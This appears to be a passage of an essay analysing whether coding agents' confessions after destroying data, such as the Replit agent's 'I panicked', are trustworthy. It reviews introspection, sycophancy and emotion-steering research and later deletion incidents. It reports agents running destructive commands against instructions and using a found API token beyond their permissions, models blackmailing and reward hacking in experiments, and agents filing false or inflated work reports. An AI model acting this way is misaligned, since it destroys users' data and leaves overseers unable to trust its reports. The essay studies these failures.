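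The reverse swap hid real tampering. In four of five subjects, it cut the probability that the model would report the tampering from at least 56 percent to below 1 percent. The swaps worked even when the researchers made them just before the model gave its verdict, so the model seems to compare its answer with its earlier intention only when a question requires it. This is consistent with an agent being able to consult its earlier states when a user asks about a command. But Asvin G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts, and they write that they do not know how the effect behaves in agent sessions, which mix the model's own text with large amounts of tool output.

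Lindsey's best-known result comes from a different test, which asks models whether they notice an injected concept. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, with no false alarms. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models notice. They added trials in which they left the model's internal numbers unchanged and only told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance. They conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. They did not repeat the odd-word test, so their criticism does not directly apply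 to it.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise found that models often detected an injected concept but named the wrong one, and that they strongly favored "apple". If a model can detect something unusual without being able to identify it, its word for the state may be little more than a common guess, and "panicked" could be one such guess.

The wording of the prompt also changes what a model reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied an injection even though its internal numbers contained clear signs of one. When the model first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no access to a state.

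### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Sometimes there is no earlier reason to find. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Up to that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so the model had not chosen different options in different runs.

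The researchers then let random sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation. The model's later preference matched that option in about 99 percent of runs, and its explanations fit the option too. In a control, the researchers wrote a choice and a reason into the text, and the model gave that reason when asked.

Random sampling probably also influenced which command the Replit agent ran, so the agent may likewise have constructed its explanation to fit the command it had already run.

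### Accepting blame

Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user "sycophancy". *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, includes a test of it. After a model answered a question, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, a model that had correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020 apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 percent of questions.

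That figure is too old to apply to a 2025 agent, but the behavior has persisted. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped an answer when the user objected. Every version further trained to be an assistant did so at least some of the time. When the user named an alternative, most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

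A model can apologize without withdrawing its claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that 58.7 percent of replies containing an apology still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1 percent of replies without one. Apologies became more common as users challenged the model more strongly, rising from 22.5 to 42.4 percent. This suggests that the Replit agent's apologies partly reflected how angry Lemkin was.

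In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the swapped-photograph experiment of Johansson and colleagues for 15 language models. Each model chose the better of two texts and gave its reasons. Wu then thanked it for choosing the other text and asked what made that text stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a text unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as clear and relevant after being told it had chosen that text.

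The models that noticed seem to have relied largely on the record. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. In another condition, Wu described the choice correctly but openly pressed the model to change it. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent among the 13 models with clean data. So a model may reliably correct a false statement about what it did and still abandon its position under pressure.

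Models also sometimes confess to habits they were not trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B 40 questions about each of several such habits. Llama confessed in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers about each of four habits, including inventing citations and promoting itself. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent. Some of Llama's confessions may be partly true, since language models occasionally invent citations without special training.

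A leading question can supply much of the detail in a model's confession. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted bad habit gave a specific, alarming confession about maximising users' engagement and gathering data. The researchers concluded that the question had largely determined the details.

Fluent self-criticism doesn't indicate accuracy either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which answer came from a teenager, then revealed the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet when it judged the answers in separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. Stereotyping is a plausible cause of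 such errors, so its diagnosis may well have been correct. But anyone who knew the task and the wrong answer could have made the same diagnosis, so it does not demonstrate self-knowledge.

### What coding agents report about their work

Two studies use SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. One of them, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), compared 435 of the agents' reports with records of the work and found that 37 percent of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

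The researchers also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. For 339 of 395 such claims, the records showed what the problem was. For the other 56, the researchers could not establish the relevant facts. The high proportion of justified admissions is a useful corrective to the laboratory work on sycophancy, but it doesn't show how often agents confess wrongly, because the researchers drew their cases from a list of known reporting problems. That list would leave out most occasions when an agent was right and gave in anyway.

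Most of the 339 claims overstated what the agent had achieved. Another 25 stated a cause that the evidence did not establish. In one session, an app played no sound, and an assessment suggested that a particular audio component might not be receiving any. The agent's final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio data, but later tests never isolated the component as the cause. The Replit agent may similarly have presented a likely explanation as definite when it claimed that its push had wiped the database.

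Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions from the same collection. An agent's final report mentioned only about one in eleven of its actions. Many of these omissions are reasonable, since few users want a list of every file the agent opened. But the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done.

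The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked a sample by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Asking a second model to check an agent's confession would be unreliable unless someone had tested that model on claims with known answers.

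### What carries over to the Replit agent

Most of these experiments used models that Replit's agent did not run on, and scores vary too widely between models for any single rate to apply to it. The exception is Lindsey's study, which included Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models that The Stack says Lemkin's agent used. If Opus 4 both ran the push and explained it, with the session's text intact, it may have had some ability to tell whether the command was its own. But nobody doubts that the agent wrote the command. Lemkin asked why it did so, and Lindsey's models made up answers to that kind of question.

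Lindsey's setting was also much simpler. Lindsey asked about a single word from one turn earlier, while Lemkin asked about a command from a long session full of code and database output. A longer record gives a model more material for a plausible story, and might make its earlier internal states harder to use. No study described here has measured these effects.

The research on pressure fits several parts of the confession: the agent's "yes" to a question that already described the offence, its score of 95 out of 100, and the growing severity of its language. It fits "panicked" less well, because the agent seems to have introduced that word itself. That explanation is more like the reasons models invented, without anyone suggesting them, for saying "bread" and for the randomly chosen option.

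None of the experiments gives the ratio needed to judge the confession, but concept injection could help measure it. Researchers would rerun the session, change the model's internal state just before the push, and see whether its later explanation changed too. Outsiders could not do this even with the full text of the session, because Anthropic does not give them access to the internal numbers of its Claude models.

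## Whether "panicked" could describe a real state

The confession raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model was in a panic-like state when it chose the schema push. The second is whether that state led the agent to write "I panicked" later, or whether the agent composed the sentence from the text in front of it. Answering one question does not answer the other, so there are four possibilities.

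| | The sentence drew on the model's earlier internal state | The agent composed the sentence from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A panic-like state was present** | True report: the confession is evidence of the panic | Lucky guess: the confession is true, but is no evidence of the panic |
| **No such state was present** | Misreading: the model picked up something real and gave it the wrong name | Invention: the confession is false |

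Some headlines stated the panic as fact, which assumes the agent accurately reported a real state, while some readers dismissed the word as a stock excuse, which assumes the agent made it up. The agent could also have guessed right by luck, like the driver who has lost his memory and correctly blames a cat. Or it could have misread a real state, like the models in experiments that noticed an injected concept but named the wrong one.

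Detecting panic before the command would therefore not show that the agent knew about it, and proving that the agent made up its explanation would not rule out panic. For the agent's explanation to be true, the panic must also have influenced the command. If the panic had no effect on it, the agent was right that it panicked but wrong about why it ran the push.

### Four senses of the word

The agent could have panicked in the ordinary sense only if its model was capable of conscious experience and felt fear as it wrote the command. Nothing on record supports either. Anthropic writes in its system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, that it is "deeply uncertain" whether its models have any form of experience. Asking a model about its experience is little help. When Anthropic traced the origins of Mythos Preview's hedged statements about its own experience, they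 often led back to training data about the uncertainty the model's character is supposed to express.

Panic can also mean what researchers call a functional emotion, a state that affects behaviour as fear does, whether or not the system feels anything. Such a state would narrow the options the agent considers and favour hasty action. To have panicked in this sense, the Replit agent would have needed a pattern of internal activations that was present before the push and made it more likely. An apparently empty database is a plausible trigger, but nobody has published measurements from the session.

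The panic could instead belong to a character the model was playing. For that to be true, the text before the command would have to make a panicking assistant a natural continuation. Lemkin's complaints and the agent's earlier admission that it had been "lazy and deceptive" might have done this, if they were still in the context.

Finally, people say "I panicked" when they mean only that they acted without checking. The record supports this sense best, since the agent changed the database without asking, despite instructions to ask first. But in this sense, the word describes the action without explaining it. It may also mislead by suggesting a lapse from normal care. Another Replit user had complained that the agent frequently ran schema pushes without checking the result, which sounds more like a habit.

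### The study of emotion concepts

The best evidence that a language model can have functional emotions comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, explains that the model first wrote stories depicting each of 171 human emotions. The researchers then extracted one characteristic pattern, or vector, for each emotion from the model's internal numbers as it processed those stories.

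The main axis along which the vectors vary runs roughly from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a philosophical assessment of this research, positions on that axis correlate 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. By itself this shows only that the model has learned how emotions relate to each other, which it could have learned from novels.

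The researchers then steered the model by adding or subtracting these vectors while it worked, much as in concept injection. In one test, the model acted inside a simulated company and knew of an affair that it could use for blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that it normally used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised this to 72 percent, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. The Decoder reports that each of the two vectors also shifted the rate in the expected direction. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage.

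Desperation also increased reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a passing score, for example by writing code that satisfies the tests without solving the problem. Peiris notes that when the researchers strengthened the desperation vector, the model cheated more but its writing showed no desperation. When they suppressed the calm vector, it also cheated more, but its writing included outbursts in capital letters and unfinished sentences.

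A state like desperation could have influenced the Replit agent's command without showing in its text, so calm messages before the push would not rule it out.

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans" under an emotion's influence, and do not claim that Claude feels anything. They also did not find a lasting mood. According to Peiris's summary of the results, the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and the same vector responds to a fictional character's situation, the user's or the model's own. An active fear vector might therefore mean only that the model was processing text about someone else who had reason to be afraid.

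### Calm agents and destructive commands

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes an experiment much closer to Replit's database deletion than the ones on blackmail and cheating on tests, and its result suggests the opposite.

The researchers collected real sessions in which Claude, working as a coding agent, took a destructive step without proper authorisation or against an explicit instruction. One behaviour they studied was altering a production database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there many times while they steered it with different vectors.

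Strengthening the vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model less likely to deliberate first and more likely to take a destructive step. Strengthening those for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. The effects were modest. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, estimates from the card's charts an increase of about 4 percent for the positive emotions and a decrease of 5 to 6 percent for the negative ones. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active, and negative ones less active, just before destructive commands.

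Anthropic's researchers had not expected this. They suggest that positive emotions make the model act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think. If the Replit agent worked the same way, it would have been more likely to run the push when relaxed than when alarmed. Complacency would then explain the deletion better than panic would, and that fits the agent's other statement that it thought the push was safe.

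The card also contains evidence on the other side. When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, its "desperate" and "frustrated" vectors rose, in some cases before it cheated. In one session, a tool returned no output in 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early and the "desperate" vector rose gradually, while the model tried increasingly strange workarounds and wrote the comment "# This is getting desperate" in its code. The "sorry" vector rose towards the end, as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

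Which of these results applies to the Replit agent depends on what it was doing. If it ran the push as a routine step after changing a table definition, the experiment on destructive commands is the better guide. If it had spent many turns failing to find the missing data, the desperation results are more relevant, but a single empty query would hardly compare with 847 failures. The rise in "sorry" also suggests that measurements taken while an agent confesses may reflect the confession rather than its state when it acted.

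Anthropic's study therefore suggests that a panic-like state could have contributed to the deletion, but doesn't confirm that one did. The study used neither of the models that press reports say Lemkin's agent ran on. About two months before the deletion, Replit (2025) announced that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The strongest published results also concern desperation, which is similar to panic but not the same, and nobody has measured any emotion vector in Lemkin's session.

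### Emotions or situations?

Peiris questions whether the vectors represent emotions. A model might instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether a step can be undone. People describe hopeless situations in terms of despair, so a vector built from stories about despair would also pick up hopeless situations. Steering with that vector would change the model's behaviour, but only because the vector is a proxy for the situation that drives it.

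In one of Peiris's examples, Mythos Preview tried to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. Its "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction odd here because the model had achieved nothing. The change would fit a model that was tracking its situation, which had gone from being stuck to having an answer. The example isn't decisive, since people also feel relieved when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem.

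Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, strengthening it should have made the model sound desperate. This argument is even weaker, because a desperate person can cheat without sounding desperate.

On this view, a true account of the Replit deletion might be that the data seemed to be missing and a repair command was available, and "I panicked" would be a translation of that into human terms.

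In *Breaking Bad* (2026), Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues tested something close to this alternative in three models with downloadable weights. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or tracing a leak, going well or badly. The stories never mentioned cheating, and the models were told to avoid emotional words. The difference between the two sets gave a vector for "task badness". They then gave a Qwen model a coding task whose tests contradicted each other, so it could pass them only by cheating, and subtracted various vectors while it worked.

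| Vector subtracted | Share of runs in which Qwen cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia, as an unrelated emotion | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

This supports the basic finding about desperation in a model from another company, but also shows that desperation was not the best description of the state. The researchers split task badness into an emotional part and a part about the task. Cheating fell to 33 percent when they subtracted only the emotional part, and was 70 percent when they subtracted only the task part. This counts against the view that the state only tracked the situation. The emotional part was a blend, closest to desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, so no single emotion word would have described it well.

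*Breaking Bad* also shows how a real state could have led to the word "panicked" in the confession. In Qwen, the desperation vector directly raises the probability of words such as "despair", "helpless" and "panic". A model in that state while answering Lemkin might have written "panicked" partly because of it. But even then, it might not have been in that state before the push.

The study gives several reasons not to read too much into such states. In 73 percent of Qwen's honest runs, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The steering doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before cheating, so the natural state probably explains only part of the behaviour. Results also varied by model. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. In Google's Gemma, steering affected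 cheating on one task but not on another.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) gives another reason for caution about labels. Researchers steered an agent with vectors for "calm" and "desperate" while it worked on hacking challenges. The two vectors point in roughly opposite directions, yet each improved the agent's score by about 2 percentage points. The first trial with "calm" had suggested a gain of 6.4 points, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the trial. Knowing that a vector is called "panic" would not be enough to predict its effect on an agent.

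### The assistant as a character

Some researchers attribute the emotion to a character that the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea at Anthropic and credits earlier versions to several writers. They include Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 described a chatbot's apparent personality as a role that the model plays.

In its first phase of training, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters by learning to predict human writing. Later training refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the model itself.

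This offers an answer to the claim that the model is only predicting text. Predicting text well can require many other abilities. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model has to be able to multiply. To continue a story about a man whose friend asks him for a reference for a job they both want, it needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. By the same reasoning, predicting what a frightened engineer will type next requires a representation of fear and its effects on behaviour.

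The effects can be real even if the fear belongs to a character. If the model represents the Assistant as panicking, it will predict what a panicking engineer would do, and in a coding agent that prediction may be a command that runs on a live database. Marks and colleagues write that assistants sometimes seem panicked and "make the sorts of mistakes that frustrated or panicked humans make". They mention Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason worse when it did. This is only a correlation, and trouble in the game may have caused both the panic and the worse reasoning.

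The same essay gives a reason not to take the confession literally. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook. Marks and colleagues explain such statements as the model drawing on human characters from its training text, and "I panicked" could have the same explanation.

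The comparison with fiction also fails in one respect. A novelist can reveal in chapter ten that the heroine was terrified in chapter three, and it becomes true in the story even if chapter three never hinted at it. The Replit agent's later message could not change what part the model was playing when it wrote the command. If the model only began playing a panicking character when it was questioned, that character could not have caused the deletion.

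Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model explains what AI assistants do. They also acknowledge that current methods may find human-like patterns more easily than unfamiliar ones, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is.

### The case that software cannot panic

What panic does in people gives a better reason to doubt the confession than the fact that the agent is only code. A panicking person's attention narrows onto the threat, decisions speed up, the body prepares to flee, and the change lasts until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, argue that these shifts are part of the emotion and not merely its results. In their view, Anthropic's study found nothing comparable in Claude, because Claude carries out the same fixed sequence of calculations for each piece of text, whatever emotion it represents, and the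 emotion vectors alter its output as any other information in the context would.

A sceptic can add that the model needs a concept of panic to write about panic, and that strengthening this concept may do no more than adding "you are panicking" to the prompt. The model would then act as its training text suggests a panicking person acts, without panicking itself, just as an actor can portray a heart attack without having one.

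This is a strong argument against felt fear, for which there is no evidence here anyway, but a weaker one against a functional state. Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or even conscious feeling for emotion. They accept that a group can have a collective fear that is not located in any one body, and they would accept emotions in a language model if its processing changed in the right ways.

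Some later findings come close to showing features of panic. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, but an agent can write more or less reasoning before it acts. In Mythos Preview, the emotion vectors changed how often the model deliberated, which resembles a change in the speed of a decision. In Qwen, task badness built up over about ten turns before the model cheated and fell sharply afterward, which resembles an episode with a beginning and an end. Neither finding shows attention narrowing onto a threat.

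So it is too strong to say that software cannot panic in any sense. But the best evidence that an emotion can affect deliberation also undermines the Replit agent's confession, because unpleasant emotions slowed Mythos Preview down. One can accept that functional panic is possible and still doubt that it led the Replit agent to delete Lemkin's data.

### What would decide it

Anthropic could look for a panic-like state even if nobody saved the model's internal activations in July 2025, because it could recompute them from a complete transcript and the original model. Researchers would measure how active the vectors for panic, desperation and calm were in the text just before the push. They would then compare these readings with those from similar moments when the agent found something wrong and asked the user what to do.

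A high reading for panic would not show whether panic affected the agent's decision to run the command. To test this, researchers could repeat the Mythos Preview experiment on Lemkin's session. They would cut the transcript just before the agent ran the command, let the model continue a few hundred times and count how often it ran the command. They would then repeat the test with the panic vector weakened and with it strengthened.

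Suppose the unaltered model ran the push in 60 percent of these continuations. If weakening the panic vector cut that to 20 percent, and weakening a random vector left it near 60, panic would be a good candidate for a cause. If weakening the panic vector didn't change the rate, "panicked" would be wrong as an explanation, even if the original reading was high. If the rate rose, as the Mythos Preview results suggest it might, panic would have been making the agent less likely to run the push.

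To test Peiris's alternative, the researchers would also need a vector for the situation of missing data itself, built from unemotional descriptions. A vector for an unrelated emotion would be a useful control, since even subtracting nostalgia reduced Qwen's cheating by 14 points. The steering would also have to be weak. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted a large amount of task badness, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. A Replit agent steered that strongly might leave the database alone only because it no longer detected that anything was wrong.

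Replit or Lemkin would have to supply the transcript, and Anthropic would have to supply the model. Even then, the result would only be a change in probability, for example that panic had raised the chance of the deletion from 20 to 60 percent.

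## Later deletions and the explanations agents gave

After the Replit incident, other coding agents destroyed users' data and then described what had gone wrong. Parts of their accounts concerned commands, files and permissions. Those parts are much easier to check than a claim of panic, because an engineer can check them without access to the model's internal numbers.

### Gemini CLI

The next widely discussed case came within days of the deletion of Lemkin's database. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, reportedly deleted the files of a user named Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out and had asked it to move some experiments into a new folder. When he wanted the files back, the agent could not find them.

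The agent wrote that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and that a review of its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". It also suggested that the command to create the new folder had probably failed without an error message, and that it had misread the later moves as successful.

"Gross incompetence" is a judgment of the agent's character, which no file on Gupta's computer could confirm. But he could check the explanation about the folder by looking for it on his disk, then running the same commands on dummy files to see where Windows put them. The same trial would confirm or refute his conclusion that each file had overwritten the one before. The AI Incident Database used the checkable part of the message in its title for the case, which refers to the agent "Misinterpreting Command Sequence".

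### PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion did more harm to other people than the deletion of Lemkin's database had. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. It found an API token, a string that works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion command. The volume held the production database, and the backups listed for it disappeared too. All this took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no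 record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses, his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it quoted a rule against guessing and admitted breaking it. "I violated every principle I was given", it wrote. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without reading Railway's documentation or checking whether other environments shared the volume.

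Railway confirmed the central fact. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and says the agent had found the token on the user's machine. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. Someone with the full session log could check whether the agent had opened the documentation before acting, but not whether it had "guessed" anything about staging, because that is a claim about what the agent believed.

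The confession, as Crane published it, also leaves out the token, which the agent needed to delete the volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's token page did not make the choice of access level obvious. Abdelwahab also says that deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour delay, while deletions through the route the agent used were immediate. Railway has since added the delay to that route. Someone who relied on the confession alone would try to make the agent guess less, but would miss the unclear token page and the missing delay.

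Crane called the confession "the agent on the record, in writing", and treated it as stronger evidence than it was. But most of his post criticises Cursor and Railway, and he argues that limits have to be enforced by the token system and the API rather than by instructions to the model.

The first reports of permanent loss were again wrong, though this time they did not come from the agent. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the only backup Crane could find was three months old. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

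### Two admissions that nobody demanded

Lemkin and Crane both questioned an agent after discovering the damage. In two later cases the agent reported the damage first.

The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page dates the earlier one to 28 July 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the schema by itself. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares versions of a schema. The command expected the address of a "shadow database", a disposable database for working out changes, but the agent gave it the address of the live database.

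In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) explains why that erased the data. At the start of every run, Prisma wiped a shadow database without asking for confirmation, then rebuilt its tables by replaying the project's migrations, the stored history of changes to the schema. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a new version that needs no shadow database, but he puts much of the blame on Prisma's older design.

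The reset affected all 22 tables. A few minutes later, the agent interrupted its routine updates to write that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The state of the tables supports the view that Prisma played a part in the deletion. Antipov reports that two of them, BlogPost and ApiKey, vanished because the outdated migrations folder had no definitions for them. A command that only deleted rows would have left all 22 tables in place, while replaying old migrations would recreate only the tables defined in those files. Nobody has published comparable evidence from Lemkin's database.

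The other case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer was using it to repair software for analysing historical stock options. He had told it to work on copies, not the originals. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last required a fresh version of the "mirror", a test copy of the project, and the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one. After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something.

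### Checking an explanation against logs and files

The developer blamed Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. For example, if Mirror\data is a junction to Project\data, a script that empties the mirror will open Mirror\data and delete prices.csv. This deletes the original file in Project\data, because the mirror never had a separate copy.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something") that the mirror contained 614 junctions. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project. These two figures add up to the log's total, but this proves little if he got the second by subtraction.

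An engineer with access to the computer could test the explanation in four steps:

1. Read the script and see whether it checks for junctions before entering a folder.
2. List the junctions in the mirror and the folders they lead to. This should still be possible, since the developer found that the script had left the junctions themselves alone.
3. Compare the missing live files with those folders. Every missing file should lie inside one of them, and live files elsewhere should have survived.
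4. Run the script on a scratch folder that contains one junction and one dummy file.

Any of these steps could disprove the explanation. If files had also disappeared from folders that no junction led to, something else must have deleted them. If the dummy file survived the last step, the script would not work as the developer supposed.

The only public analysis so far is the developer's, and he has deleted the Reddit post in which he gave it. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The published reports also don't show that the agent itself identified the junctions, and in its quoted message the agent admits the damage but doesn't explain it.

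In another case Claude did name the cause. The author of *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* gave Claude the log of a session that had wiped a Mac. It picked out this command:

```bash
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first part of the command deletes everything listed after it without asking for confirmation, and "~/" stands for the user's entire home folder. Claude needed only the log and the meaning of "~/" to identify the command, and anyone who reads the log can see that it was right. Claude also wrote that the earlier session had included "~/" by accident, which is plausible, but the log doesn't show this.

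Logs can also show that an agent was not at fault. One developer reported that Claude Code kept destroying unsaved changes to a project, but later found that the cause was a separate tool they had built and left running.

### Whether news coverage changed

None of the five Replit headlines in the AI Incident Database mentions the shared database or any other technical cause. Two say the AI went "rogue".

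Coverage of PocketOS was more varied. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) built its headline around an apology, but the confession Crane published contains none. The article also wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* kept the older language, but its subheading focused on the cloud provider's backups. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* took its title from the agent's explanation and used the confession to draw readers in, then described the token and the missing safety check. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* began with the agent's access to production and covered the agent's explanation later.

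Two outlets were more sceptical. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* told readers to take the details "with a grain of salt", partly because some came from the chatbot itself. Most of the Replit coverage had no such warning. In France, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) led with the online critics who blamed Crane.

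Journalists wrote very different headlines about the same 48,000 deleted files. On 25 September, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* said that Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted them. On 27 September, also on TechRadar, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) led with the agent's admission and added that it "then apologized". On 28 September, SC Media UK, relying on TechRadar's reporting, put the cause in its headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

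Tom's Hardware reported on two other deletions. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes the agent's "Sorry, typo", then says the agent had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* includes no apology and attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", a clash between names in a program.

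The table sorts thirteen of the later headlines, including any subheading that forms part of the title.

| What the headline features | Reports |
|---|---|
| An admission or apology, without a technical cause | Mallett, Fadilpašić, InternetUA, Antipov (September) |
| An admission or apology, with a technical cause | Antipov (July), Tom's Hardware ("Sorry, typo") |
| A technical cause alone | SC Media UK, Tom's Hardware ("variable collision") |
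| The damage, or an agent going rogue | Computing, TechSpot, The Verge, TechRadar |
| Blame for the user | Baba Aissa |

Six of the thirteen articles on later incidents feature an admission or apology, so this practice has continued. Four give a technical cause, which none of the five articles on Replit did, and none of the thirteen attributes an emotion to the agent. These articles are few and not a systematic sample, and reporters also had more information about the later incidents. Railway, for instance, published a detailed explanation within days.

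Readers still argue about words such as "confess". In the FreeBSD forum thread *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one user objected that a model that predicts text can no more confess than a tarot deck can. Another replied that "confess" was accurate enough for an agent that had listed the rules it broke. The second user then asked whether anyone could plausibly explain why the agent had deleted the data, which the list of broken rules did not do.

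### What to ask an agent after a failure

An agent can still save an investigator a lot of time by quickly searching a long session, picking out the commands that changed something, and suggesting causes that a tired developer might overlook. Its answers are most useful when each one cites a line in a log or a file on disk.

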